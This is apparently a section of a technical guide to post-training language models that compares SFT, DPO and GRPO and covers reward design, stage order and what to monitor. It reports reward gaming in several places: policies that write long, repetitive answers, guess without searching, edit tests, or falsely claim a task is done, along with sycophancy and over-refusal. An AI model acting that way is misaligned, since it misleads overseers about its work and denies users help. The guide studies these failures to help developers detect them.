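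## Combining the signals in one model

Because no single signal covers both correct arithmetic and good explanations, developers often train one model on several. According to Verma, this should work because the model learns form from SFT, taste from preference tuning, and judgement from reinforcement learning with a verifier. If so, each stage should add something the others can't, and later stages should preserve earlier gains. Experiments give good support for the added gains, but whether they survive later training depends heavily on how the developer combines the stages.

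### Mathematics and chat in one small model

Besides comparing DPO with GRPO on separate tasks, Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on both mathematics and chat. They used online DPO throughout, with the same verifier and reward model as in those comparisons. In the table, GPT-4o judges the two chat benchmarks.

| Training | Math500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
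| None | 47.4 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 15.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 13.2 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 31.7 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Neither signal could replace the other. Training on mathematics raised the AlpacaEval score by 4 points, compared with 31 for training on chat. Training on chat alone lowered the Math500 score by 12 points. Training on mathematics first did not prevent this loss, as the chat stage then lowered the score from 58.7 to 33.3, slightly below that of the model never trained on mathematics.

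The opposite order worked much better. Training the chat model on mathematics raised its Math500 score from 35.0 to 54.7 and its AlpacaEval score from 62.8 to 71.9, although this stage contained no chat requests. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that the chat benchmarks include some mathematics and programming questions, which a reward model alone doesn't teach a policy to answer. That doesn't explain why the same kind of training added only 4 points to the original model. Perhaps the chat model had more to recover because chat training had made it worse at mathematics.

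The highest AlpacaEval score, 78.8, may come from more chat training rather than from combining signals. The chat-only run used 1,000 requests and lasted up to 1,500 updates, while the chat stage that followed mathematics used 100,000 requests and could last for 15,000 updates. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much larger model from the same family, scored 43.5 on AlpacaEval and 67.2 on Math500 without any of this training. The 8-billion-parameter model's 35-point lead on AlpacaEval probably comes partly from learning a style that AI judges favor, so all the chat scores should be read with some caution.

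A model trained on both tasks at once nearly matched the specialist in mathematics and slightly outscored the chat-only model on chat. The researchers used twice as many mathematics problems as chat requests because about half of the problems produced no pair for DPO to learn from. At that ratio, a batch of 32 prompts would contain about 21 problems and 11 chat requests, and each task would supply roughly the same number of usable pairs.

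Mathematical performance may have fallen when chat came last because training no longer rewarded correct answers. Performance held up in the mixed run, even though the policy was held just as loosely to its reference model as in the chat stage ($\beta = 0.01$, instead of the 0.1 used for mathematics) and the maximum number of updates was the same. The obvious difference is that correct answers were still rewarded in the mixed run. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from one starting model and one update rule.

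### Olmo 3's mixture of rewards

The Olmo team trained its model with SFT, then DPO on stored preference pairs, then reinforcement learning. The last stage used both verifiers and an AI judge, and *Olmo 3* lists a different reward for each kind of task.

| Task | Reward |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference answer, otherwise 0 |
| Code | 1 if every test passes, or the share of tests passed (the team tried both) |
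| Precise instructions | 1 if the answer meets every constraint, otherwise 0 |
| Chat with a reference answer | AI judge's score from 0 to 1, after comparing the two answers |
| Open-ended chat | AI judge's score from 0 to 1 |

The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model was trained on about 105,000 prompts, roughly a fifth of them chat. The judge was Qwen3 32B with reasoning turned off. The same model, with reasoning turned on, had generated the chosen answers for the DPO stage. The two stages therefore used different kinds of signal, but both signals reflected some of Qwen3 32B's tendencies.

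Rewards of different kinds can have very different spreads. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a mathematics problem, and the one right answer gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0. After subtracting the group's average, the right answer has an advantage of 0.875. If a judge scores eight answers to a chat request, giving one 0.8 and the rest 0.7, the best answer's advantage is only 0.0875, a tenth as large. If the developer also divides by the standard deviation, as the original GRPO does, both advantages become 2.65, so a slight preference that may be noise has as much influence as the difference between right and wrong.

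The Olmo team didn't divide by the standard deviation, and an experiment at Amazon supports that choice for noisy judges. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a web-search agent with and without the division, using scores from an AI judge that gave partial credit and sometimes graded the same answer differently. Accuracy on held-out questions rose from 55.8% to 64.8% without the division and from 49.7% to 58.7% with it, and was lower with the division at every matched check. That stage used only one kind of reward, but the arithmetic is the same when a batch mixes several.

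DPO avoids the problem of signals having different scales because it uses only the order of the answers. In their mixed run, Lanchantin and colleagues converted both a verifier's 0 or 1 and a reward model's unbounded score into a preference for one answer over another.

### Did Olmo 3 need both DPO and reinforcement learning?

The Olmo team tested whether the DPO stage was worth keeping by running the same reinforcement learning recipe for 1,000 steps from the SFT model and from the DPO model. They compared the resulting models by their average score on ten benchmarks.

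| Training | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 45.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 48.6 | 75.9 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 50.2 | 82.3 |

DPO alone raised the average by 2.6 points and reinforcement learning alone by 1.8. Together they raised it by 4.0, just short of the 4.4-point sum, which suggests that the two methods taught the model largely different things.

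DPO and reinforcement learning also improved different abilities. DPO helped programming most and made the model slightly worse at following precise instructions. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded instruction following directly, reversed that decline but lost a little of the programming gain. The pattern is clearer in the released 7-billion-parameter model, whose scores are averages over three runs. Its instruction-following score on IFEval fell from 77.9 after SFT to 75.9 after DPO, then rose to 88.2 after reinforcement learning. Its programming score on LiveCodeBench rose from 67.8 to 75.1 after DPO and was 75.2 after reinforcement learning.

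The table makes the comparison of starting points look more reliable than it is. Each score comes from a single run, and the team filtered the training prompts separately for each starting model, so the two reinforcement learning runs didn't use identical data. The DPO route also had extra training and extra help from Qwen3 32B, so part of its lead could be due to that help rather than to DPO itself.

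Including chat data scored by an AI judge in the final training mixture didn't reliably preserve chat performance. The 7-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval score rose slightly in the last stage, from 50.6 to 52.1, but the larger model's score fell during its extended run.

### Rufus-Air's eight stages

Chang and colleagues divided the training into more stages. They started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open base model with 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for any one token. After SFT on nine million public examples, they ran seven stages of reinforcement learning, each starting from the model the previous stage produced. The table gives one target benchmark for each stage.

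| Stage | Source of the reward | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Answer checks and puzzle checkers | GPQA (science): 68.2 → 73.5 |
| Programming | Tests | LiveCodeBench: 68.6 → 75.9 |
| Precise instructions | Code and an AI judge | IFBench: 63.8 → 77.8 |
| General tool use | Check of the final state of a database | MCP-Atlas (tool use): 35.0 → 42.8 |
| Programming agent | Tests | SWE-bench Verified: 65.6 → 67.8 |
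| Search agent | AI judge with the correct answer | BrowseComp (web search): 34.2 → 37.2 |
| Open-ended replies | Reward model | Arena-Hard, creative writing: 38.6 → 53.0 |

The team ordered the stages mainly by how easily a policy could game the reward. Stages scored by programs that check answers or run tests came early, and the stage scored by the reward model came last. Training on precise instructions came third, even though an AI judge graded some of the criteria. Chang and colleagues reasoned that the policy was already fairly good at this task, so the judge would have few chances to make mistakes, and they saw no serious gaming.

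The details of each reward also affected the policy's behavior. For precise instructions, an answer earned credit only if it met every requirement. When the team added about ten optional criteria per request, the policy began writing long, repetitive answers to satisfy as many as possible. In the search stage, a bonus for presenting an answer in the right format taught the policy to guess without searching. The team removed the bonus and gave positive rewards only to attempts with at least two successful tool calls.

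Putting the softest reward last prevents later stages from building on a policy that has already learned to game a judge. Chang and colleagues write that this order also shortens the time a policy has to exploit the reward, but putting a stage last doesn't make it shorter, so the developer also has to stop it early. Nor does the order protect what the model learned before, as the team acknowledges, because every stage changes the same parameters.

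Stages with hard rewards can also reduce earlier gains. The GPQA score fell from 73.5 after the reasoning stage to 67.9 after the programming stage, then recovered after the instruction stage to 71.1 in one evaluation and 73.4 in another. Because those two evaluations of the same model differ by 2.3 points, part of the earlier drop may be noise.

One part of the order has more direct evidence. Training on precise instructions helped more after the reasoning stage than immediately after SFT, especially on the most complex requests. The team attributes this to the model's need to reason about several constraints before it can satisfy them all. Chang and colleagues say that earlier experiments and the available computing power shaped the rest of the order. They also say that some of their conclusions come from experience without full ablations, and that they haven't shown this order to be the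 best.

SFT also contributed much of the model's performance. Before any reinforcement learning, the model beat the GLM team's own post-trained version of the same base model on two instruction benchmarks and both AIME years tested. SFT was also the most expensive training stage the team could account for.

### The last stage of Rufus-Air

Chang and colleagues call the final stage RLHF, although no people judged answers during it. An open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored the policy's newly generated answers, GRPO updated the policy, and a penalty discouraged long replies. They used this stage because replies had grown longer during earlier training without becoming more useful, and no earlier stage had checked them for harmful or incoherent content.

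The team could have used the stored human preferences in HH-RLHF for DPO. Instead, it used only the dataset's 75,815 prompts in training, because it wanted the reward to act on the policy's own answers. This choice fits the earlier finding that fresh answers work better than stored ones for chat, but the team reports no DPO run for comparison, so the experiment doesn't test that finding.

Scores rose by 14.4 points on creative writing and 6.0 on hard prompts. On the three benchmarks that the team monitored during the stage, scores changed by at most 1.3 points: IFBench rose from 80.0 to 80.7, AIME 2024 fell from 85.0 to 83.75, and AIME 2025 stayed at 90.0. On Seal-0, a search benchmark that the team did not monitor during the stage, the score fell from 54.0 before the stage to 51.4 for the finished model. Rufus-Air still scored lower on creative writing than the GLM team's own version, at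 53.0 compared with 60.3.

### Why one model lost its mathematics and the other didn't

Lanchantin and colleagues and the Amazon team both used a reward model in the final stage of training, but only the Llama model got worse at mathematics. The two final stages differed in several ways at once.

| | Llama, mathematics then chat | Rufus-Air, final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Change in mathematics | Math500: 58.7 → 33.3 | AIME 2024: 85.0 → 83.75 |
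| Length of the stage | Up to 15,000 updates | About 60 updates |
| Prompts | Requests that users had sent to ChatGPT | Short conversations about helpfulness and harm |
| Control on length | None in the reward | Penalty for long replies |
| Model | 8 billion parameters | 106 billion, with 12 billion active |

The most obvious possible explanation is length of training. Both teams used the same learning rate, but Lanchantin and colleagues' policy took hundreds of times as many steps as Amazon's, so it had far more opportunity to drift. Counting steps exaggerates the difference, though, because each of Amazon's used about 1,900 answers and each of Lanchantin and colleagues' used at most 32 pairs. Lanchantin and colleagues' shorter chat-only run, which also made the model worse at mathematics, went through at most 48,000 prompts, counting repeats, which is only about twice the roughly 22,000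 in Amazon's final stage.

Chang and colleagues provide better evidence that the prompts matter, because they tried several sets on their own model. Training on HelpSteer3, which has broader and more complex requests, made scientific reasoning and instruction following worse, while the reward rose only slowly. The reward model also couldn't judge whether answers met complicated constraints, so the team excluded instruction-following and agent prompts. Even HH-RLHF damaged programming and instruction following until the team removed examples with missing or degenerate responses. The team gives no figures for these failed runs, but the pattern suggests that a reward model does the most harm on requests it can't grade. Requests sent to ChatGPT include many of these.

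The starting model's contribution is harder to judge. A larger model may be able to change its style without affecting its mathematical ability. Rufus-Air also reasons in a separate section before it replies, and the final stage aimed to improve the reply. Lanchantin and colleagues didn't ask Llama to reason separately, so a change in how it wrote replies could also change how it solved problems. Neither team tested these explanations, so they remain conjecture.

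Whichever explanation is right, a developer who finishes training with a soft reward can keep some verifiable problems in the batch, as in the mixed Llama run, and stop when scores on those problems begin to fall. The Llama results are also a reason to try the opposite order, with chat before mathematics. However, the comparison between the two orders isn't entirely fair to the one Amazon chose, because the mathematics stage held the policy more tightly to its reference model than the chat stage did.

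### Stage order and a model's opinions

Benchmark scores can miss other effects of stage order. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied opinions by training three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on survey questions whose majority answers differed between two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. They varied the share of training data reflecting each group from 0% to 100% and used five sequences of SFT, DPO and GRPO.

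Every sequence exaggerated the imbalance on questions that the training data covered. For example, if 70% of the training answers came from one group, the trained model expressed that group's opinion more than 70% of the time. The exaggeration was strongest for SFT alone and for sequences ending in DPO. It was weakest for SFT followed by DPO and then GRPO, the order the Olmo team used. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers followed the proportions in the data more closely.

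This doesn't show that ending with GRPO makes a model fairer. Only the last stage in these runs used unbalanced data, and GRPO may have exaggerated the imbalance less because it changed the model less. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that DPO makes the model confident, so the answers in a GRPO group tend to be the same and provide little signal.

Their next experiment fits this reading. They gave Llama models various political leanings, then tried to restore balance with one more stage of training. A second round of SFT restored it from every starting point when the new data were nearly balanced. DPO needed a clear majority of opposing opinions to correct a strong leaning. Some sequences with GRPO couldn't restore balance with any mixture of opinions, and the order SFT, DPO, GRPO kept the most of the original leaning.

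An early leaning could also make the final one harder to change. Among models that favoured Republican answers after two stages of training, those that had favoured them from the start changed less under all five interventions the researchers tried. One intervention changed 10% of the answers from models that had started neutral, but only 2% from models that had leaned Republican throughout.

The experiments used multiple-choice questions and rewards based on the same opinions as the training data, so they provide little evidence about ordinary verifiers for mathematics. But they suggest that a developer shouldn't rely on a later GRPO stage to remove an unwanted trait. Olmo 3 is a practical example, since its sycophancy rose during DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning.

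### The case for fewer stages

A strong model evidently doesn't need all three methods. *Olmo 3* notes that most recent recipes for reasoning models had left out preference tuning, because developers saw it as a way to match human tastes and not to improve reasoning. Rufus-Air has no DPO stage either, and it beats the GLM team's version on every benchmark reported except creative writing.

The Olmo team's comparison is the best evidence on the other side, but DPO may have served mainly as a head start that took little compute. Reinforcement learning from the SFT model finished 2.2 points behind the full sequence after 1,000 steps. On the larger Olmo model, scores were still improving when the team stopped at 2,300 steps. A longer run might therefore have closed the gap, and the team didn't report a comparison that gave both routes equal compute. A head start is still useful because reinforcement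 learning is slow. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it originally took about 15 days, and about six after the team improved its software.

Developers who can afford to generate and judge new answers during training may also not need to train the policy on stored pairs. Lanchantin and colleagues' mixed run covered chat and mathematics in a single stage without doing so, and Amazon's final stage also scored new answers. These recipes still use stored comparisons to train the reward model that grades the policy, a step that using a prompted AI judge avoids.

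So the case for using several sources of signal is stronger than the case for using several update rules. The Llama model needed separate rewards for mathematics and chat, but it learned from both through online DPO. Rufus-Air used GRPO, or a close relative of it, with tests, judges and a reward model. Olmo 3 benefited from DPO before reinforcement learning, but the two stages also used different data and rewards, so we can't credit the benefit to the change of method alone.

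Developers can also train a separate specialist for each kind of task, rather than put one model through every stage. They then teach a single model to imitate all the specialists on answers it generates itself. Chang and colleagues cite DeepSeek's 2026 report on its V4 model for this approach but didn't try it. The mathematics specialist would need no training on chat, though the final model would still have to learn both.

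## Choosing for a particular task, with worked cases

A developer can settle most of the choice before training by taking five measurements in order. They require about 20 hours of expert grading, assuming 200 answers and 200 pairs at three minutes each. The thresholds below are working rules, and practitioner reports from 2026 support some of them and contradict others.

### Can a program check what matters?

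The developer lists what a good answer must do and marks the items that a program could check. If these cover most of what matters, an expert grades 200 of the policy's answers without seeing the program's verdicts. In an illustrative audit, 120 answers are wrong and 80 are correct. The program accepts 6 of the wrong ones (5%) and rejects 8 of the correct ones (10%). With samples this small, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11% for false acceptances and from 5% to 19% for false rejections. Even if the program had accepted none of the 120 wrong answers, its true rate of false acceptance could still be about 2.5%.

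*Checking the Checkers* (2026) combines the two error rates into one number:

$$J = 1-\rho^{+}-\rho^{-}$$

$\rho^{+}$ is the share of wrong answers that the program accepts, and $\rho^{-}$ is the share of correct answers that it rejects. In the example $J = 0.85$, so the training signal is 85% as strong as a perfect verifier's. At $J = 0$, the verdicts contain no information.

Random errors may do little harm well short of that point. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) added random errors to a verifier for code. The policy's best average score on unit tests was 0.892 when both error rates were 5%, 0.869 when both were 30%, and 0.781 when both were 50%, where $J = 0$. Raising the error rates from 5% to 30% therefore lost only about a fifth of the 0.11 lost by raising them to 50%. Most settings had a single run, though.

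Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous, so the expert should count the program's mistakes and sort them by kind. If five of the six wrongly accepted answers share a feature, the developer should repair the program before training. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) notes that error rates can change over time, which is a reason to grade another 100 accepted answers partway through the run.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues kept a programming problem only if its tests accepted more than 90% of known correct solutions and rejected more than 90% of known wrong ones, which is a reasonable minimum for test accuracy.

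### How often does the policy succeed?

The developer next samples eight answers to each of a few hundred prompts, because GRPO learns only from groups with mixed rewards. The average over all prompts is more reliable than the result for any one prompt. A policy that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about two thirds of the time, so a score of zero out of eight doesn't mean that the policy can't solve the problem.

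Practitioners agree more about the upper limit on a prompt's solve rate than about the lower one. In most stages, Chang and colleagues dropped prompts that the policy solved seven or eight times out of eight (more than 80%). They usually also dropped prompts it never solved, but kept them for programming because the policy might solve them later. For web search, they kept only questions solved one to three times out of eight. Verma recommends data on which the starting model succeeds 20–80% of the time. But in the study of security flaws, removing both the easiest and the hardest prompts lowered GRPO's score.

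A sensible compromise is to drop the easy prompts and keep the hard ones that a stronger model can solve at least once. Chang and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b for this check. It also removes problems whose reference answers are wrong.

If almost every prompt scores zero, the policy needs demonstrations or labelled pairs first. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters to base their answers on a supplied passage, which they rarely did before training. Five GRPO recipes raised the score by at most 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1, while DPO brought the models close to the maximum on questions like those in its training pairs.

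### Do labelled pairs exist, and do they resemble the policy's answers?

Pairs labelled by customers or editors are worth more than pairs labelled by a model, which a judge can replace cheaply.

Who wrote the answers also matters. If people wrote all the chosen answers and a model wrote all the rejected ones, DPO will learn every difference between the two sources. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) trained on such pairs to make a model's teaching more varied, and found limited improvement. For essay feedback, its first DPO settings made training unstable and produced malformed text. A model trained to imitate the human comments instead overused questions, which appeared in 41.5% of its comments but 27% of the human ones.

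The developer can measure how far the pairs are from the policy by comparing the average log-probability per token that the policy gives to the stored answers with the average it gives to its own. In the *Humanline* experiments, the quarter of stored answers that were least likely under the starting model made the worst training data, so those are the first to drop. A colleague can also try to sort 50 stored and 50 new answers by origin. If the colleague gets about half of the 100 right, the two sets look alike, while a score of 90 means that the pairs teach the policy about answers it no longer writes.

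### Does an AI judge agree with experts?

Experts choose between 200 pairs of the policy's own answers, and the judge sees each pair in both orders. If its verdict changes with the order, the pair counts as half a success. The precision depends on the number of pairs:

| Pairs | Margin of error at 75% agreement |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±12 points |
| 100 | ±8 points |
| 200 | ±6 points |
| 400 | ±4 points |
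| 800 | ±3 points |

If a judge's measured agreement is 75% on 200 pairs, its true agreement rate is probably between 69% and 81%. A sample of 200 is enough to reject a judge that is close to guessing, but not to rank two judges that score 75% and 72%.

The same 200 pairs can reveal a bias toward longer answers. In an illustrative audit, the experts prefer the longer answer in 130 pairs, and the judge agrees in 111 of them (85%). They prefer the shorter answer in the other 70, and the judge agrees in only 39 (56%). Its overall agreement is 75%, but its agreement in those 70 pairs is only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. Training against this judge would probably make answers longer.

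The target for an AI judge's agreement with an expert should depend on how often experts agree with each other. For *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), one expert labelled 320 responses to users who disagreed with a model, and a second expert labelled 100 of them. On one fine distinction, the judge's agreement with the first expert was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two experts' agreement with each other was 0.54, so it would have made no sense to demand 0.8 from the judge.

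*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) observes that researchers often check a judge on whatever examples are convenient and seldom justify how many they use. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends choosing the examples at random, writing the judge's prompt using separate data, and collecting at least 30 human labels for each condition. That minimum is for correcting a judge's scores in an evaluation. It is too small for deciding whether to train against a judge, since 30 pairs leave an uncertainty of about 15 percentage points either way.

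Even good agreement doesn't guarantee a safe run, as the experiments with gpt-oss-120b showed.

### What can the developer spend?

Suppose a run has 500 updates, each with 64 prompts and eight answers per prompt, for a total of 256,000 answers. Scoring them costs about $256 at the price Rao and Callison-Burch paid, a tenth of a cent per answer. Comparing every pair of answers to the same prompt, in both orders, takes about 1.8 million calls, or about $1,800 at the same price per call.

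Generating the answers often takes more compute than judging them. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) estimated 11 hours for SFT and 33 for DPO on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre processor, and used four H100s for GRPO. An agent may run a hundred searches or commands for each answer, so a developer should time 20 complete attempts before planning a run.

The measurements lead to a starting point:

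| What the measurements show | Where to start |
|---|---|
| A program checks most of what matters, and the policy sometimes succeeds | GRPO with the verifier |
| A program checks only some requirements | A rubric, with the critical checks as gates |
| The policy almost never succeeds | SFT on demonstrations or DPO on pairs, then measure again |
| People's choices exist and resemble current answers, and the budget is small | DPO |
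| Experts can write down the standard, and a judge applies it about as well as they do | Fresh answers scored or ranked by the judge |
| None of these | Collect demonstrations or expert labels before training |

### Competition mathematics

When the developer has thousands of problems with known answers and the model solves some of them, the choice is GRPO with a verifier. Chang and colleagues used a reasoning problem set that also included science and puzzles, and 83.5% of its prompts asked for a marked final answer that a program could match against a short reference.

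The program's most likely error is to reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) keeps the program as the main check and has a small language model reconsider only the answers the program rejects. This recovers some correct answers, but the developer must also audit the model's decisions, because it may accept wrong answers.

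DPO on pairs from a strong and a weak model is the second choice. It becomes the better choice if the policy solves almost none of the problems or the developer needs to keep answers short. A policy that already solves nearly all the problems may have little left to learn from them, and harder problems would be more useful than another run on the same ones. Chang and colleagues' model, for example, scored about 90% on AIME 2025 and 2026 before its reasoning stage and slightly lower on both afterwards, although its science score rose by five points.

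An early sign of trouble is a growing share of answers that hit the length limit. In that reasoning stage, the share rose from about 3% to 15–20% after about 40 batches, and the team excluded those answers from training. In the programming stage, doubling the limit nearly eliminated such answers, and the reward began to rise again.

The developer should test the model the way people will use it. After Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model, its AIME 2024 score rose from 10.0% to 26.7% when it answered without extended reasoning, but fell from 45.8% to 22.2% when it used extended reasoning.

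### Repairing code with an incomplete test suite

The signals are the project's tests, its history of accepted repairs, and reviewers who can read a limited number of patches. GRPO with tests is still the first choice, but only after the developer has added tests and kept some out of training. A model can write extra tests, although Venkatkrishna and colleagues note that automatically written tests often don't cover some of the code's behaviour.

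If no test covers empty files, every repair that mishandles them passes, and the policy can learn to write such repairs, so the reassuring result about random errors doesn't apply here. Equipment failures need separate treatment. When a test machine crashed or timed out, Chang and colleagues removed that attempt from its group, because scoring it as zero would have penalised the policy for a fault it didn't cause.

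The second choice is to sample repairs once, have reviewers or a judge label them carefully, and run DPO. This should be the first choice if reviewers find that many passing repairs are wrong, say more than one in five, and nobody can write tests for the missing cases. Carefully judged pairs also did better than a crude reward in the security-flaw study. The first sign of failure is a widening gap between pass rates on the tests used in training and on the hidden ones. Patches that edit the tests or recognise particular inputs are stronger evidence.

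### A support assistant with 20,000 past customer choices

Each record contains a customer's question, two draft replies and the one the customer preferred. The developer can start by training with DPO on 19,000 pairs and keep 1,000 for testing, enough to measure accuracy to within about three percentage points.

The developer should check the records first. Suppose customers chose the first draft 58% of the time. If the company showed the drafts in random order, this preference only adds noise. If the older model's draft always came first, the labels mix customers' taste with the effect of position, and the developer should discard those records or give them less weight. Customers also can't tell whether a reply states the refund policy correctly, so the developer needs a separate check on such facts.

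The second-best option is to train a reward model on the same choices and use it to score fresh replies. This becomes the best option if the stored drafts no longer resemble the assistant's replies, because fresh replies made a large difference to chat performance in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments.

The choice also changes if the assistant carries out actions, such as cancelling an order, because a program can then check the final state of a test database. Chang and colleagues based the reward only on such checks in their general tool-use stage, which used artificial tasks. Their model's score on a set of simulated retail conversations rose from 74.0 to 83.8.

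The first warning may come from outside the training data, when more customers have to write again about the same problem. If accuracy on the 1,000 held-out pairs is rising at the same time, the assistant has become better at predicting old choices but not at solving problems.

### Summaries of long reports

For summarising reports, the signal to choose is an AI judge that scores fresh summaries against a rubric. Code can count the words in a summary, and experts can list the facts it must include, but few organisations have thousands of recent comparisons, because comparing summaries fairly requires reading the whole report. The judge should check each claim against the relevant passage and separately check for the required facts.

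A developer can test this judge by planting errors, for example by having an editor change one figure in each of 100 good summaries. If the judge catches 80, its true detection rate is probably between about 71% and 87%. If it misses most of the errors, the better choice is the runner-up, which is to train the model to imitate a stronger model's summaries after people have corrected them.

Budget can also reverse the choice. If a report is, say, 30,000 tokens long, judging eight summaries of it separately means reading 240,000 tokens of report text for one prompt. The developer can reduce this by giving the judge only the passages cited for each claim, though the judge may then miss a contradiction elsewhere in the report.

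Vagueness is the first failure to look for. A summary that says revenue "changed considerably" gives the judge no figure to check, so a policy rewarded only for accuracy may learn to leave figures out. If it does, the number of specific claims per summary will fall before readers complain.

### When to refuse dangerous requests

Suppose a team wants a model to withhold dangerous help without refusing harmless requests. The team has written rules, experts who can interpret them, and a collection of requests that includes harmless ones with alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process. An AI judge suits this case. It applies the rules to answers the model writes during a short training run that mixes dangerous and ordinary requests. An answer that gives dangerous help should receive no reward, however polite it is.

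DPO on expert-labelled pairs is the second choice, but it is better if the judge disagrees with the experts on borderline requests and the experts can label answers from the current policy. Likelihood displacement is a particular danger with refusal pairs, so the developer should remove pairs whose two answers are very similar and track the probabilities of both answers.

Refusals of harmless requests are the first thing to watch. Chang and colleagues reduced the number of training conversations in which the right response was to decline, to prevent excessive refusal. With 500 harmless test requests, a rise in refusals from 3% to 6% is unlikely to be due to chance. Complying with dangerous requests is the opposite error and needs a separate test. Even if the policy handles all 300 dangerous requests in a test correctly, its true failure rate could still be about 1%.

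### A web-research agent that writes a report

A research report has no single reference answer, but the developer can collect factual questions that do. The developer first trains the model on those questions with GRPO, to teach it to search, and then trains it on reports with a rubric.

Chang and colleagues show how much preparation the first part needs. They began with 36,614 questions and removed about a quarter because the model could answer them without searching. Of the rest, the model always solved 31.4% and never solved 15.5%. They kept only the hard but solvable questions, which left about 2,200. Malformed tool calls could halve the reward. After 40 steps, scores on three search benchmarks had risen by three to five points. The team also required two successful tool calls, but an agent could meet that rule without using what it found, so they read some of the records too.

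For the report, the developer should check the agent's account of its work against the log. Sun and colleagues treat an agent's statement that it is done as a claim to verify. In their tests of computer-using agents, an AI judge that only looked at the supplied observations accepted 15% to 28% of failed runs. A program can confirm that the agent opened each cited page, and a judge can then compare the page with the claim.

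Imitating a stronger agent's successful research is the second choice, but it becomes the first choice if the policy almost never finds the answer or each attempt is too expensive. Citations to pages the policy never opened are the clearest early sign of failure. A fall in the number of searches is harder to interpret. In Chang and colleagues' run, the number fell at first because both successful and unsuccessful attempts became shorter, and accuracy kept rising.

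### What to watch during training

Most failures show up in at least one of five measurements. One of these, entropy, measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is zero when the policy always puts all its probability on one token.

| Measurement | Reading | Probable meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | Rises while held-out quality is flat | The reward favours length | Add a length penalty, and stop if the rise continues |
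| Answer length | Falls sharply | Answers are more concise, or they omit work or refuse | Read 50 answers, and stop if required content is missing |
| Entropy | Falls below a quarter of its starting value | Answers are becoming alike | Save a copy, and stop if rewards within groups are also equal and held-out quality isn't rising |
| Entropy | Rises steadily without better held-out quality | The policy is drifting | Strengthen the KL penalty or lower the learning rate |
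| Groups with equal rewards | More groups are all correct | The prompts have become too easy | Add harder prompts or stop |
| Groups with equal rewards | More groups are all wrong | The prompts are too hard, or the checker can't read the answers | Read the failures before changing the data |
| Reward and a held-out human or second-judge score | Both rise | Training is working | Continue |
| Reward and a held-out human or second-judge score | Reward rises, held-out score is flat at two checks | The useful gains may be over | Stop and keep the earlier version |
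| Reward and a held-out human or second-judge score | Reward rises, held-out score falls | Reward hacking | Stop, return to the last good version and repair the reward |
| Tasks not trained | Scores fall by more than chance at two checks | The policy is losing other abilities | Mix those tasks into training or stop |

The entropy rule adapts one from Verma, who suggests acting when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps. He describes runs whose entropy fell from about 0.4 to below 0.05 as they collapsed, and reports that such warnings appear 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. His figures come from his own small-budget runs and don't transfer directly. In Chang and colleagues' search stage, entropy instead drifted up from 0.72 to 1.12 until they added a small KL penalty. Comparing entropy with the run's own starting value is therefore safer than using a fixed number.

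A policy that has found good answers should become more certain, so low entropy alone isn't a reason to stop training. Verma's automatic stopping rule also requires that rewards hardly vary and held-out scores aren't improving. A flat start doesn't always mean failure either. In one of his mathematics runs, accuracy rose from 1.2% to 5.0% in the first ten steps and reached 29.7% after 20.

The held-out score has to come from people or from a judge not used in training. In their final stage, Chang and colleagues tracked scores on new prompts every five steps, but those scores came from the same reward model they used for training. Such a check can show whether an improvement extends to new prompts, but it can't reveal an error that affects the reward model's scores on all prompts.

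Small tests can also lead a developer to stop a good run by chance. If experts compare 200 answers from the current policy with answers from the starting one, a 55% preference for the current policy is consistent with no improvement, since the margin of error is about seven points either way. The stopping rules for a flat held-out score and for untrained tasks therefore require a second check. If someone reading the answers confirms that the policy is cheating, the developer should stop at once.

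Developers should test the model on other tasks after every training stage. Chang and colleagues trained a programming agent, then put the model through two more stages. The finished model had lost the agent stage's gain on SWE-bench Verified, and the team couldn't tell which later stage was responsible because it hadn't run the benchmark between those two stages.
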